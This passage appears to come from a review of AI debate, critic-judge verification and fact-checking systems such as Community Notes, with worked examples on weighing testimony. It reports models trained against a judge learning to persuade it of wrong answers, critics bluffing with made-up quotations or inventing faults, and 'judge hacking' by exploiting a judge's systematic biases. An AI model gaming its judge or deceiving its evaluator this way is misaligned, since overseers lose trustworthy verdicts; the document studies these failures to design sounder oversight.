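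One model, roughly in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a problem as the generator and then wrote a short critique of the solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read both the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, the generator scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and on its own it solved 66.7% of the test problems.

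At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for a model whose judge saw only the solution. A model trained with the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point difference is small and comes from only four training runs with a critic and three without. The researchers also warn that their statistics overstate certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

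After accuracy peaked, the reward kept rising without a critic while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. These later results matter more because developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall in a subject without an answer key, so they need a method that does not depend on stopping at the right moment.

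The critic helped only because the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

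Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a length limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. It would also make it harder to present evidence that comes in many small pieces. A critic can point out a wrong sign in an equation in one sentence, but dating the baker's photograph from a car, a missing extension and the shape of a doorway takes longer because each step needs its own support.

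The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solution. Instructions to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. When a critic objects to nearly everything, an objection is about as likely for a correct solution as for a wrong one, so the fact that it objected is almost no evidence, and only the content of the objection can help the judge.

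In mathematics, the judge can often check the debaters' claims, and in two debates it did so using only what was on the page. In one, the generator found a lower bound for a quantity and treated it as a value the quantity could reach. The critic pointed out that the quantity could not reach it, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In the other, the critic objected to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge repeated the derivation and dismissed the objection.

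### No outside results without a proof

The judge's instructions in this experiment allow a solution to use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate degree without proving them. The judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on a more advanced outside result, such as a theorem from a paper or a solution from a blog post, without including a complete proof of that result. The instructions warn that the generator "might attempt to cite non-existent results as facts", and leave the judge to decide what counts as advanced.

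Requiring the generator to prove the theorems it cites is a much stricter standard than checking that a citation exists. The judge has no search tool, so it cannot look up whether a theorem is real. Under this rule it doesn't need to, because inventing a theorem doesn't help the generator if it has to prove the theorem anyway.

The rule can still cause false rejections. Under the same instructions, the verdict depends on whether the final answer is correct. But if a solution reaches the correct answer by citing a real theorem without proof, the rule requires the judge to mark it wrong. Kenton and colleagues did not run the experiment without the rule, so its effect on the results is unknown. The standard instructions for the generator do not mention the rule, so a model would have to discover it through lost reward.

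These drawbacks are probably small in mathematics. Competition problems seldom require advanced results, and a generator that knows a theorem may be able to prove it or solve the problem without it. More importantly, a proof can fully replace the reference, because a reader who follows every step doesn't need to know who first proved the theorem or whether that person was trustworthy.

A judge that accepts only claims derivable from facts that every graduate knows would have to mark a resident's eyewitness report of a flood incorrect, however honest and careful she was, because the flood cannot be derived from those facts. The same rule would reject every true claim that rests on somebody's observation, including most of history and the measurements in scientific papers.

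The rule would also make the judge ignore the difference between good and bad testimony. A mathematician could satisfy it by adding a page to a proof, but a witness could not satisfy it at all. Two independent residents who remember the flood are strong evidence for it, yet the judge would treat their testimony the same as an anonymous rumour because neither has given a proof.

### Checking the critic or taking its word

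A judge may not check an argument even in subjects where it can. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles with coloured grids. One system proposed an answer, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree, and the judge ruled on whether the answer was correct.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did its own checking. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the gains came from these conditions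 or from general ability.

Some judges did less of their own checking when a critic was present. The model gpt-oss-20B did its own work in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under full debate. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own work in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. Another AI model labelled these behaviours and no person has checked the labels, but the drop is large.

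According to Elasky and colleagues, the less successful judges summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. In one case, a program gave the wrong output for the input 0. The critic correctly identified 0 as the failing input but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge wrongly stated in a table that the program handled 0 as a special case, and passed the program with a confidence of 0.99. Working through two lines of arithmetic would have shown that the program failed.

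A judge makes a mistake if it treats a debater's speech as testimony when it could check the claims itself. If the debate is about whether a flood reached a school, the judge may have to rely on testimony, and it then needs to assess how reliable the speaker is. A critic that has only read about floods did not witness this one, so its opinion that the water never reached the school has little value.

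The table shows how different kinds of help affect a judge's errors on the logic puzzles, with each error given as a share of all verdicts.

| What the judge saw | Gemini 3 Flash: right answers rejected | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong answers accepted | Claude Opus 4.5: right answers rejected | Claude Opus 4.5: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 10.8% | 13.3% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
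| The answer and its author's defence | 0.8% | 18.3% | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| The answer and one critique | 0.0% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| A full debate | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 18.5% |

When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only an answer that it could not reproduce, it rejected about a third of the correct answers. An explanation from the answer's author nearly eliminated these false rejections but made both judges accept more wrong answers. A critic that was free to agree with the answer reduced false rejections at least as much, and led to fewer false acceptances than the author's explanation. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate. These results are encouraging for true claims that look odd at first, although the judges could check every argument against the worked examples in the puzzle.

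Instructing a judge to verify claims can lead it to reject a correct answer. In one programming debate, the judge rejected correct code that had passed all ten tests and that both debaters had judged correct. It claimed that the code would overwrite the last item in a list under a certain condition, although the line above prevented that. It then gave two contradictory accounts of what the program would print, both wrong.

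The judge's instructions had told it to trace the code itself and to be sceptical of the author's defence. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the same judge did much better under consultancy and slightly better under debate, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. But the simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse. Telling a judge to check for itself is useful only if it can do so. A judge that cannot run the program or visit the school may invent a check that looks real.

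Critics also invented problems, more often where a judge would find them harder to expose. They wrongly objected to a correct answer in 0.8 to 1.7% of the logic puzzles and in 3.0 to 10.7% of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily test a false rule about a puzzle against its examples, while a false account of what a program does can seem plausible to a judge that isn't running it. A judge would find it even harder to expose an invented reason to doubt a witness.

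### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual claims that most people know little about. They chose ten scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. One pair concerned whether a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000 happened on a commercial flight or a test flight. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Neither debater had privileged access to the answers, so any advantage over the judge came from the model's own knowledge and skill.

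Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a second group of people, who questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance. About half the people in each group began with a mistaken belief about the general subject, so starting accuracy should have been near 50%. The debate group's lower start may be due to chance.

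The improvement is evidence that a debate can shift mistaken beliefs, but it is less impressive than it looks because judges who abandoned their beliefs and guessed at random would have risen to 50%. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the gap of about nine points between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Judges' confidence was a useful signal of accuracy, however. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall after the debate, and 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

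Results for AI judges were mixed. The models in the table received no instructions about what to believe beforehand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
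| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

Most of the AI judges already knew the answers and had little room to improve, so the comparison with people is uneven. In another test, the researchers told the models to hold a correct or mistaken belief about the subject, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4's did not improve. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping.

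The drop in Gemma 3 4B's accuracy is more worrying. It chose the right answer nearly three-quarters of the time before the debate, but did no better than chance after reading both sides. A judge that cannot check either side's claims may abandon a correct answer because the argument against it is well written.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its systematic errors instead of by being right. If a judge always makes the same mistake in a recognisable kind of case, a debater can learn to make other cases resemble that kind, whereas if it makes random mistakes in 10% of cases, a dishonest debater wins some of those by luck but cannot plan for them.

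Training makes judge hacking likely because it rewards whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players. They suggest it is easy to learn because a weakness in the judge may be the same for every question, while mathematical skill has to be learned for many different kinds of problem. Consistent with this, rewards from a judge carried over to new problems more fully than rewards from true answers did.

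When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including made-up quotations. Adding a reply from the generator helped the judge considerably. A program that checks quotations would catch the made-up ones, but it would miss misleading ones, as the hidden-passage example shows.

Debaters could learn to exploit any of the biases described in earlier sections. If a judge gives every document more weight than every witness, a debater with a worthless document can beat one with an honest witness. Removing one bias helps only until debaters learn in training to exploit another, so being able to check claims itself protects a judge for longer.

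Another possible defence is to use several judges whose errors differ. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues that favours diverse juries. In their own experiments, weighting human judges' votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any method, 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Panels made of copies of one AI model, which all have the same weaknesses, gained little from voting, and judges in the minority often gave way to the majority even when the minority was right.

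### Questioning a witness who is not there

Debate resembles cross-examination in court, except that instead of questioning the witness, an AI debater questions another AI system arguing on the witness's behalf. None of the four studies tested claims that rest on an absent witness, so the likely results have to be inferred from how questioning provides evidence.

An answer is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose the resident's report has raised the probability of the flood to 0.89, or odds of 8 to 1, and the judge asks her how she knows the year. She has a 60% chance of tying the flood to a specific event, such as her daughter's first term at the school, if it happened, and a 20% chance if it did not.

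| Who answers the question about the year | Likelihood ratio of the answer | Probability of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| The resident, who names a specific event | 3 | 0.96 |
| The resident, who cannot | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| A debater who has never spoken to her | 1 | 0.89 |

The debater in the last row has no information about the resident's daughter. It can guess, invent an answer or admit it does not know, and it would do the same whether or not the flood had happened. If the judge finds an invented answer convincing, the questioning makes the verdict worse.

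The opposing debater has the same limitation. It can correctly argue that people often misremember dates after four decades, but it would say the same of any witness of the resident's age, and the likelihood ratio of 8 already allows for ordinary errors of memory. If the judge lowers the probability again, her claim loses because the debater argued well, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

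A debate can still test testimony against other evidence. A debater with a search tool might find that the school opened in 1991, which would strongly undermine the testimony, or that heavy rain fell on the valley in 1987, which would slightly support it. A debate can also test whether a witness's statements are consistent, if there are enough to compare.

The resident's message to the fact-checker was only two sentences long, so an opponent's failure to find a contradiction in it is almost no evidence in her favour. A long recorded interview would give the debaters something like the hidden passage. A program could confirm that she said the words a debater attributes to her, and the opponent could search the full recording for a contradiction, such as a remark that she moved to the village in 1989. If the opponent found none, the judge could reasonably count that in her favour.

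## Designing verifiers that can weigh testimony and non-textual sources

Debaters who have never spoken to the resident cannot test her memory. A designer could give a verifier a way to contact her, and could also change what it records about her, how much evidence it requires and what it does when it remains unsure. Researchers have tested separate scores for separate questions about a source, graders that look up evidence, and systems that publish something only when people who usually disagree agree on it. This section also proposes structured records of testimony, standards of evidence that vary with the claim, and a reward for leaving a claim open, though only indirect evidence supports these proposals. All of these designs depend on how sure a verifier must be before it accepts a claim.

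### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the claim is a mistake with a probability of 1 − p, so it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)C < pR, or p > C / (C + R)

If a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. One resident's report, which raised the probability of the flood to 0.89, is enough. If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful, perhaps because the verdict releases a large compensation payment, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. One report is then not enough, but two independent reports are, because they raise the probability to 0.985.

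The claim passes when its odds exceed C/R. Starting from even odds, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio above 4 in one case and above 20 in the other. If there is a 20% chance that the second resident is repeating the first, their two reports have a combined ratio of 24, which is enough in both cases. If the chance is 50%, the ratio falls to 13, which is below the stricter threshold of 20.

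The threshold depends on how much harm errors would do, not on the type of evidence. A verifier that accepts a newspaper's claim at 0.85 and refuses a witness's claim at 0.89 is inconsistent, unless mistakes about the witness's claim would do more harm. Designers who count only the harm from false acceptances in effect set R to zero, which raises the threshold to 1, a level no evidence can exceed.

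A verifier that can answer "not enough information" (NEI) has a third option. If the penalty for leaving the claim open is A, the verifier should accept only when (1 − p)C is less than A and reject only when pR is less than A. With C = 4, R = 1 and A = 0.4, it accepts above 0.90, rejects below 0.40 and leaves the claim open in between. The single report at 0.89 now falls just short of acceptance. When waiting or asking again carries a small penalty, the verifier should require stronger evidence before accepting or rejecting.

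### Separate scores for existence, support, reliability and truth

A single score that combines several criteria hides which one a claim failed. In tests of *GitSearch* (2026), a system that drafts fact-checking notes, annotators gave one "factuality" rating that covered whether a note was correct, whether its sources were accessible and credible, and whether they supported it. A true note with an inaccessible source could therefore lose marks on the same rating as a false note.

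In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. They checked separately whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of its cited claims had support. Averaging the three scores would have given about 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on support, scored 98.7%, 95.7% and 76.8%.

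The separate scores also showed a decline that an average would have obscured. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%.

The support scores may be too harsh. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been intended to support. The judge also gave 0 to any claim that the page contradicted, omitted or left uncertain. *DEER* (2025) adds a separate reliability check, but it labels sources by type and classes all personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. A resident's post about the flood would fail that check even if she had witnessed it herself.

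A better verdict on her claim would have four parts: she exists, her statement supports the claim, her report has a likelihood ratio of about 8, and the probability of the flood is 0.89. The main drawback is extra work for the judge. The likely abuse is that a company could advertise that all its links work without disclosing whether the sources support its claims.

### Graders that open the source

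A grader that cannot see the evidence is more likely to reject claims that the evidence supports. Kumar and colleagues measured this by showing judges 1,100 human-labelled claims, each alone and then with its source document. The document cut the share of supported claims wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 for three judges without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the weakest judge with the document beat the strongest without it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that a judge without the necessary evidence relies on its prior beliefs and may penalise a valid approach that it does not know.

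Giving a judge more material can increase its false complaints. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints about each error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. When judges checked summaries of news articles, adding a correct human-written summary beside the article raised the share of sound sentences flagged from 31% to 70%. The researchers suspect that the judge treated whatever the summary left out as unsupported, mistaking omission for contradiction. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false complaints by about a seventh. When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

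A tool-using grader can also keep looking when one search fails. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that could not find a legal citation in CourtListener, a database of court opinions. The agent then searched the web and found a federal court filing that quoted it. *CiteAudit* (2026) recommends such wider searches because bibliographic databases have gaps. The GPT-5 case is only one example, however, and a second document can repeat an invented reference.

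Tools can compare pictures as well as text. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts notes for X's Community Notes. Before the program submits a note on a post with a picture or video, a model examines high-resolution screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If the note alleges that a picture is out of context, a cited page must contain exactly the same picture. Such a rule could have caught the chatbot that confused a damaged house in Morocco with one in Ukraine. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, do not measure this step's accuracy separately.

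Opening every source for every claim is expensive, so *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets a judge request checks only on claims that could affect its assessment. A different model, with its reasoning switched off, opens the cited pages, then runs a limited search if necessary. The judge receives the findings and records what remains unresolved. The full system agreed with people on 69 of 80 comparisons between research reports, but that figure does not measure how much the checks contributed.

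Anyone who knows that a grader searches the web can plant pages for it to find, as happened in the bixonimania experiment. Limiting the grader's searches makes it easier to mislead, because a few planted pages may be all it finds.

### When to call somebody

Search tools cannot reach some evidence. The researcher Renee DiResta built an AI note writer to correct rumours about the 2026 US midterm elections. She explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. An official may also explain an incident on Facebook, where people can read it but her program may not be able to. With a fresh rumour, somebody who knows the circumstances has to investigate first. Her program then depends on a journalist or fact-checker to publish what the official has already said.

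A verifier could instead send such questions to a person who can telephone or visit. The threshold formula shows when this is worth the money. Take the case in which a false acceptance costs 20 and a false rejection costs 1. With one report and a probability of 0.89, the verifier should reject the claim, at an expected cost of 0.89. Now suppose that somebody telephones the second resident, who has not discussed the flood with the first:

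- There is a 72% chance that he remembers the flood. The probability rises to 0.985 and the verifier accepts, at an expected cost of 0.31.
- There is a 28% chance that he does not. The probability falls to 0.64 and the verifier rejects, at an expected cost of 0.64.

The call reduces the average loss by 0.49, to 0.40. It is worth making if the resources it uses amount to less than about half the loss from a false rejection. If the loss from a false acceptance is only 4, the verifier would already have accepted the claim on one report, and the call reduces the average loss by only 0.22.

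Phone calls remain impractical for routine scoring in training, but developers could check a sample of reports by phone and use the results to correct the likelihood ratios the verifier assigns to similar reports. People could abuse the service by submitting many trivial claims or by giving an accomplice's phone number.

### Agreement among raters who usually disagree

Community Notes uses human judgement on a much larger scale. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and X shows a note under a post only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the core of the algorithm. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the algorithm models it as

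predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, iₙ is the helpfulness of note n, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. The algorithm estimates these values from all the ratings. Its basic rule publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In a simplified example, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and the raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call a note helpful, and ten at −1 call it unhelpful. The values that fit are iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If both sides had called it helpful, iₙ would be 0.7 and fₙ would be 0, and X would show the note.

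*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. Three studies have since compared how often AI and human notes reach readers: *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Writers on Community Notes* by the R Street Institute, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* by De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026).

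| Study | Period | AI notes that X showed | Human notes that X showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker (one AI writer) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The results differ partly because Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same sample of posts, where the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. To account for this, they also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged slightly higher in helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18). This comparison is better evidence of quality than either set of publication rates.

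In June 2026, Miller and colleagues' AI program wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by an AI system. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a scheme meant to empower ordinary users now depends on a tiny group of people who run bots. People still decide which notes X publishes, but errors shared by a few programs can affect many notes.

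The published notes are mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of its sample entirely accurate. The trade-off is that many good notes never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. The company NewsGuard found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Meta uses a similar system, and Mantzarlis reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) that its notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

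Truong and colleagues simulated how this happens. The algorithm withheld only 1.3% of helpful notes when each of 2,000 honest raters judged every note, but more than 40% with a realistic number of ratings per note. It withheld every helpful note once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful. Real raters may behave differently, but a small hostile group has more power to block notes than to publish bad ones.

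Unapproved notes can also do harm. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly dated an MSNBC video of crowds at a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts that screenshots of it spread and became the basis for a post by Senator Ted Cruz.

With testimony, this kind of agreement mainly helps guard against bias. If residents claiming compensation and council officials both think a photograph shows the school, neither side's interests explain that conclusion. But raters who have never been to the village add no first-hand evidence, however many of them agree. The notes also do little to support a true claim that people doubt. R Street Institute found that AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they can't submit one confirming that a post is true.

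AI writers also cite institutions more than people do. Li and Bakker's program cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human-written notes, and cited posts on X in 4.2%, compared with 18.7%. Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources. The praise may well be deserved, but a first-hand account is more likely to appear in a post than in a Reuters report.

### A record for testimony

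A verifier usually receives testimony as a sentence in a message, without the details that determine its weight. Designers could instead store testimony as a typed record with fixed fields, as a library catalogue stores an author and a date. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the resident | What the verifier can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Named, with an address in the village | Whether two reports come from the same person |
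| How she knows | Saw the water from the school gate | Whether she is repeating somebody else |
| Her interest | No claim for compensation | How likely she would be to report a flood that never happened |
| Who collected it | A local journalist, who asked 12 people | Whether anyone left out those who remember no flood |
| Whether anyone can question her | Yes, by telephone | Whether a further check is possible |

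The verifier would use these entries to estimate how likely she would be to give this report if there had been a flood, and how likely if there had not. If a field is empty, the estimate should stay at the average for similar witnesses, because a person who was never asked about her interests has not concealed them.

A study of the corrections that users suggest for AI-drafted notes on X provides some indirect evidence that a model could fill in parts of such a record. De and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 10,458 of these suggestions by purpose, practicality and the evidence they offered. It agreed with two human annotators about the evidence almost as well as they agreed with each other. It classed 48.8% of the suggestions as impossible to verify independently because they contained neither a link nor a testable claim. The categories did not include first-hand knowledge, so the study does not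 show that a model can recognise a witness.

The record takes time to complete and exposes the witness's identity and interests to whoever can read it. If claimants fill it in themselves, they can easily lie by entering "saw it myself" and "no interest", so each entry should show who confirmed it.

A record with visible gaps would also let people respond to them. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted automated tools to point out uncertainty and missing information. Shin goes further in *Legible Machines, Contestable Truths*, arguing that people should be able to dispute an automated verdict and submit evidence against it. A resident who learned that her claim had failed for lack of a date could help supply one by mentioning her daughter's first term at the school.

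### Evidence that fits the claim

A verifier should expect different evidence for different claims. DiResta separates election claims that an official website should settle, such as when polling places close, from rumours about something suspicious that has just happened, such as a video of a ballot worker doing something strange. For these rumours, there may be no reliable account for hours because officials are busy running the election.

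A verifier could apply this by estimating, before it searches, whether a written record ought to exist, where it would be and how soon it would appear. It could then use the silence formula given earlier to convert an empty search into a likelihood ratio. Failing to find closing times on an official site counts heavily against a claim about them, but if the verifier finds no explanation of a video posted ten minutes ago, that is almost no evidence, and it should leave the claim open and search again later.

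The acceptance threshold depends on the harm that errors would cause. A claim that a village flooded must reach the same probability as any other claim with the same stakes, but witnesses and photographs can count as evidence for it. Accepting such evidence already allows for the scarcity of records, so lowering the threshold for the same reason would allow for it twice.

People could exploit this design by making claims that no record could contradict. Someone who believes in a cover-up can always say that the documents were destroyed. The verifier should therefore base its expectations about surviving records on similar events, such as other floods in the district, and ignore the claimant's account of why nothing survives. That requires research on which events leave records, which would take a lot of work for subjects that nobody has studied. The matched-claim test proposed earlier could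 measure whether the change reduces false rejections without letting more false claims through.

### A reward for leaving a claim open

A verdict of "not enough information" does not help the resident if models are still trained on a score that rewards leaving out her testimony. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives a cited claim 1 point if its source fully supports it, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, so a claim gets the same −1 whether its source contradicts it or doesn't address it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes a judge with separate labels for contradicted claims and insufficient evidence, but one of its two scores is the share of all claims that are supported, so deleting a witness's uncited claims still raises that score.

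X's rules for AI note writers treat undecided cases more carefully. A writer's daily quota depends on

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

Miller and colleagues explain that the hit rate calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. Undecided notes with ten or more ratings still count in the denominator. Writers have a strong incentive to raise their hit rate, since a rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500. A verifier could be scored in a similar way, with no penalty for leaving a claim open after a thin search but some penalty for leaving it open after a search that should have found a record.

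However, giving every unsettled claim the same score will not work. Suppose a model earns 1 for each supported claim, −1 for each contradicted claim and x for each unsettled claim. If x is negative, the model can raise its score by deleting the resident's claim. If x is positive, it can raise its score by inventing details that nobody can check. If x is zero, keeping or deleting her claim makes no difference to the score.

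Verifiers could avoid this problem by separating claims with a traceable speaker from claims without one. DR Tulu, the research model described earlier, cites passages by their identifiers, and developers could give the user's message an identifier too. The model could then write "A resident recalls that water reached the school" and cite the message, and the judge could confirm that the message contains this. The citation reward would rise from 0.88 to 1.00, the same as for deleting the claim. A marking criterion that asks for relevant testimony from the user would then make including the claim score higher than deleting it. "Water reached the school in 1987", stated as a fact, would remain undecided until the evidence passed the threshold.

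This would add little to the cost of training. The model could not invent a witness, because every message has to exist, but a user still could.

### Invented witnesses

The strongest objection to all these designs is that an AI system can easily invent many witnesses, each with a name, an address, family details and a slightly different account of the flood. The earlier figure of 8 for the resident's report was based on a 0.1 chance that she would report a flood that never happened, and it did not account for mass-produced testimony.

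To include it, let g be the chance that somebody has fabricated the whole set of reports, whether or not the flood happened. Otherwise, each of n independent residents reports it with a probability of 0.8 if it happened and 0.1 if it did not. When all n reports arrive, their combined likelihood ratio is

[g + (1 − g) × 0.8ⁿ] / [g + (1 − g) × 0.1ⁿ]

The table gives the resulting probability of the flood, starting from even odds.

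| Chance that the reports are fabricated | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| 2% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Testimony becomes completely uninformative only in the last row, but it stops being sufficient much sooner. At the threshold of 0.80, one report is enough if g is below about 12%, and two are enough if it is below about 17%. At the threshold of 0.95, two reports fail once g exceeds about 2.3%, and no number of reports is enough above about 2.5%, because whoever invented two witnesses could as easily have invented ten.

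Fabrication rates can realistically exceed these limits wherever anyone can respond anonymously. When Warren and colleagues advertised online for fact-checkers to interview, they received more than 200 spurious responses and 31 genuine ones. They identified the spurious ones by fast completion times, broken portfolio links and incoherent answers. Nothing indicates that AI wrote the spurious responses, and a current chatbot could avoid all three signs.

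An identity check reduces g, the share of fabricated sets of reports among those that reach the verifier. Suppose half of all sets are fabricated, and a check stops 98% of those and none of the genuine ones. One fabricated set then gets through for every 50 genuine ones, so g falls to about 2%. One report now gives a probability of 0.87 and two give 0.96, so the verifier can meet both thresholds again, though it only just meets the stricter one. To meet the stricter threshold with two reports, the check has to stop about 97.7% of the fabricated sets.

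Simple checks may not achieve that. X requires a verified email address and telephone number from anyone who runs an AI note writer, but one operator can still run several accounts. A check against the school's old register would be much harder to defeat, and it would show that the witness had a reason to be there. A signed C2PA record can tie a recording to a device, but it can't show that the speaker is honest.

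Most of the designs above depend on checking that witnesses are real. A fabricated witness can have a complete testimony record, and separate scores will correctly show that the invented statement supports the claim. Standards that allow for unrecorded events are the most vulnerable, because they rely on testimony when no document can expose a lie. Raters who have never visited the village cannot tell whether a witness lives there. The best protection is to have someone call or visit the witnesses, and even visiting a small random sample would make fabrication riskier.

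Identity checks also cause false rejections. If half the genuine residents are unwilling or unable to prove who they are, half the single-witness claims lose their only evidence. The reports that pass also become somewhat weaker evidence, because a larger share of them are invented. The people who drop out may be those with the most to fear, such as the photographers in Shiraz who pointed their cameras at the ground. Some of them may testify if a journalist or lawyer confirms their identity and keeps it secret, but the verifier then has to judge whether that intermediary is honest.
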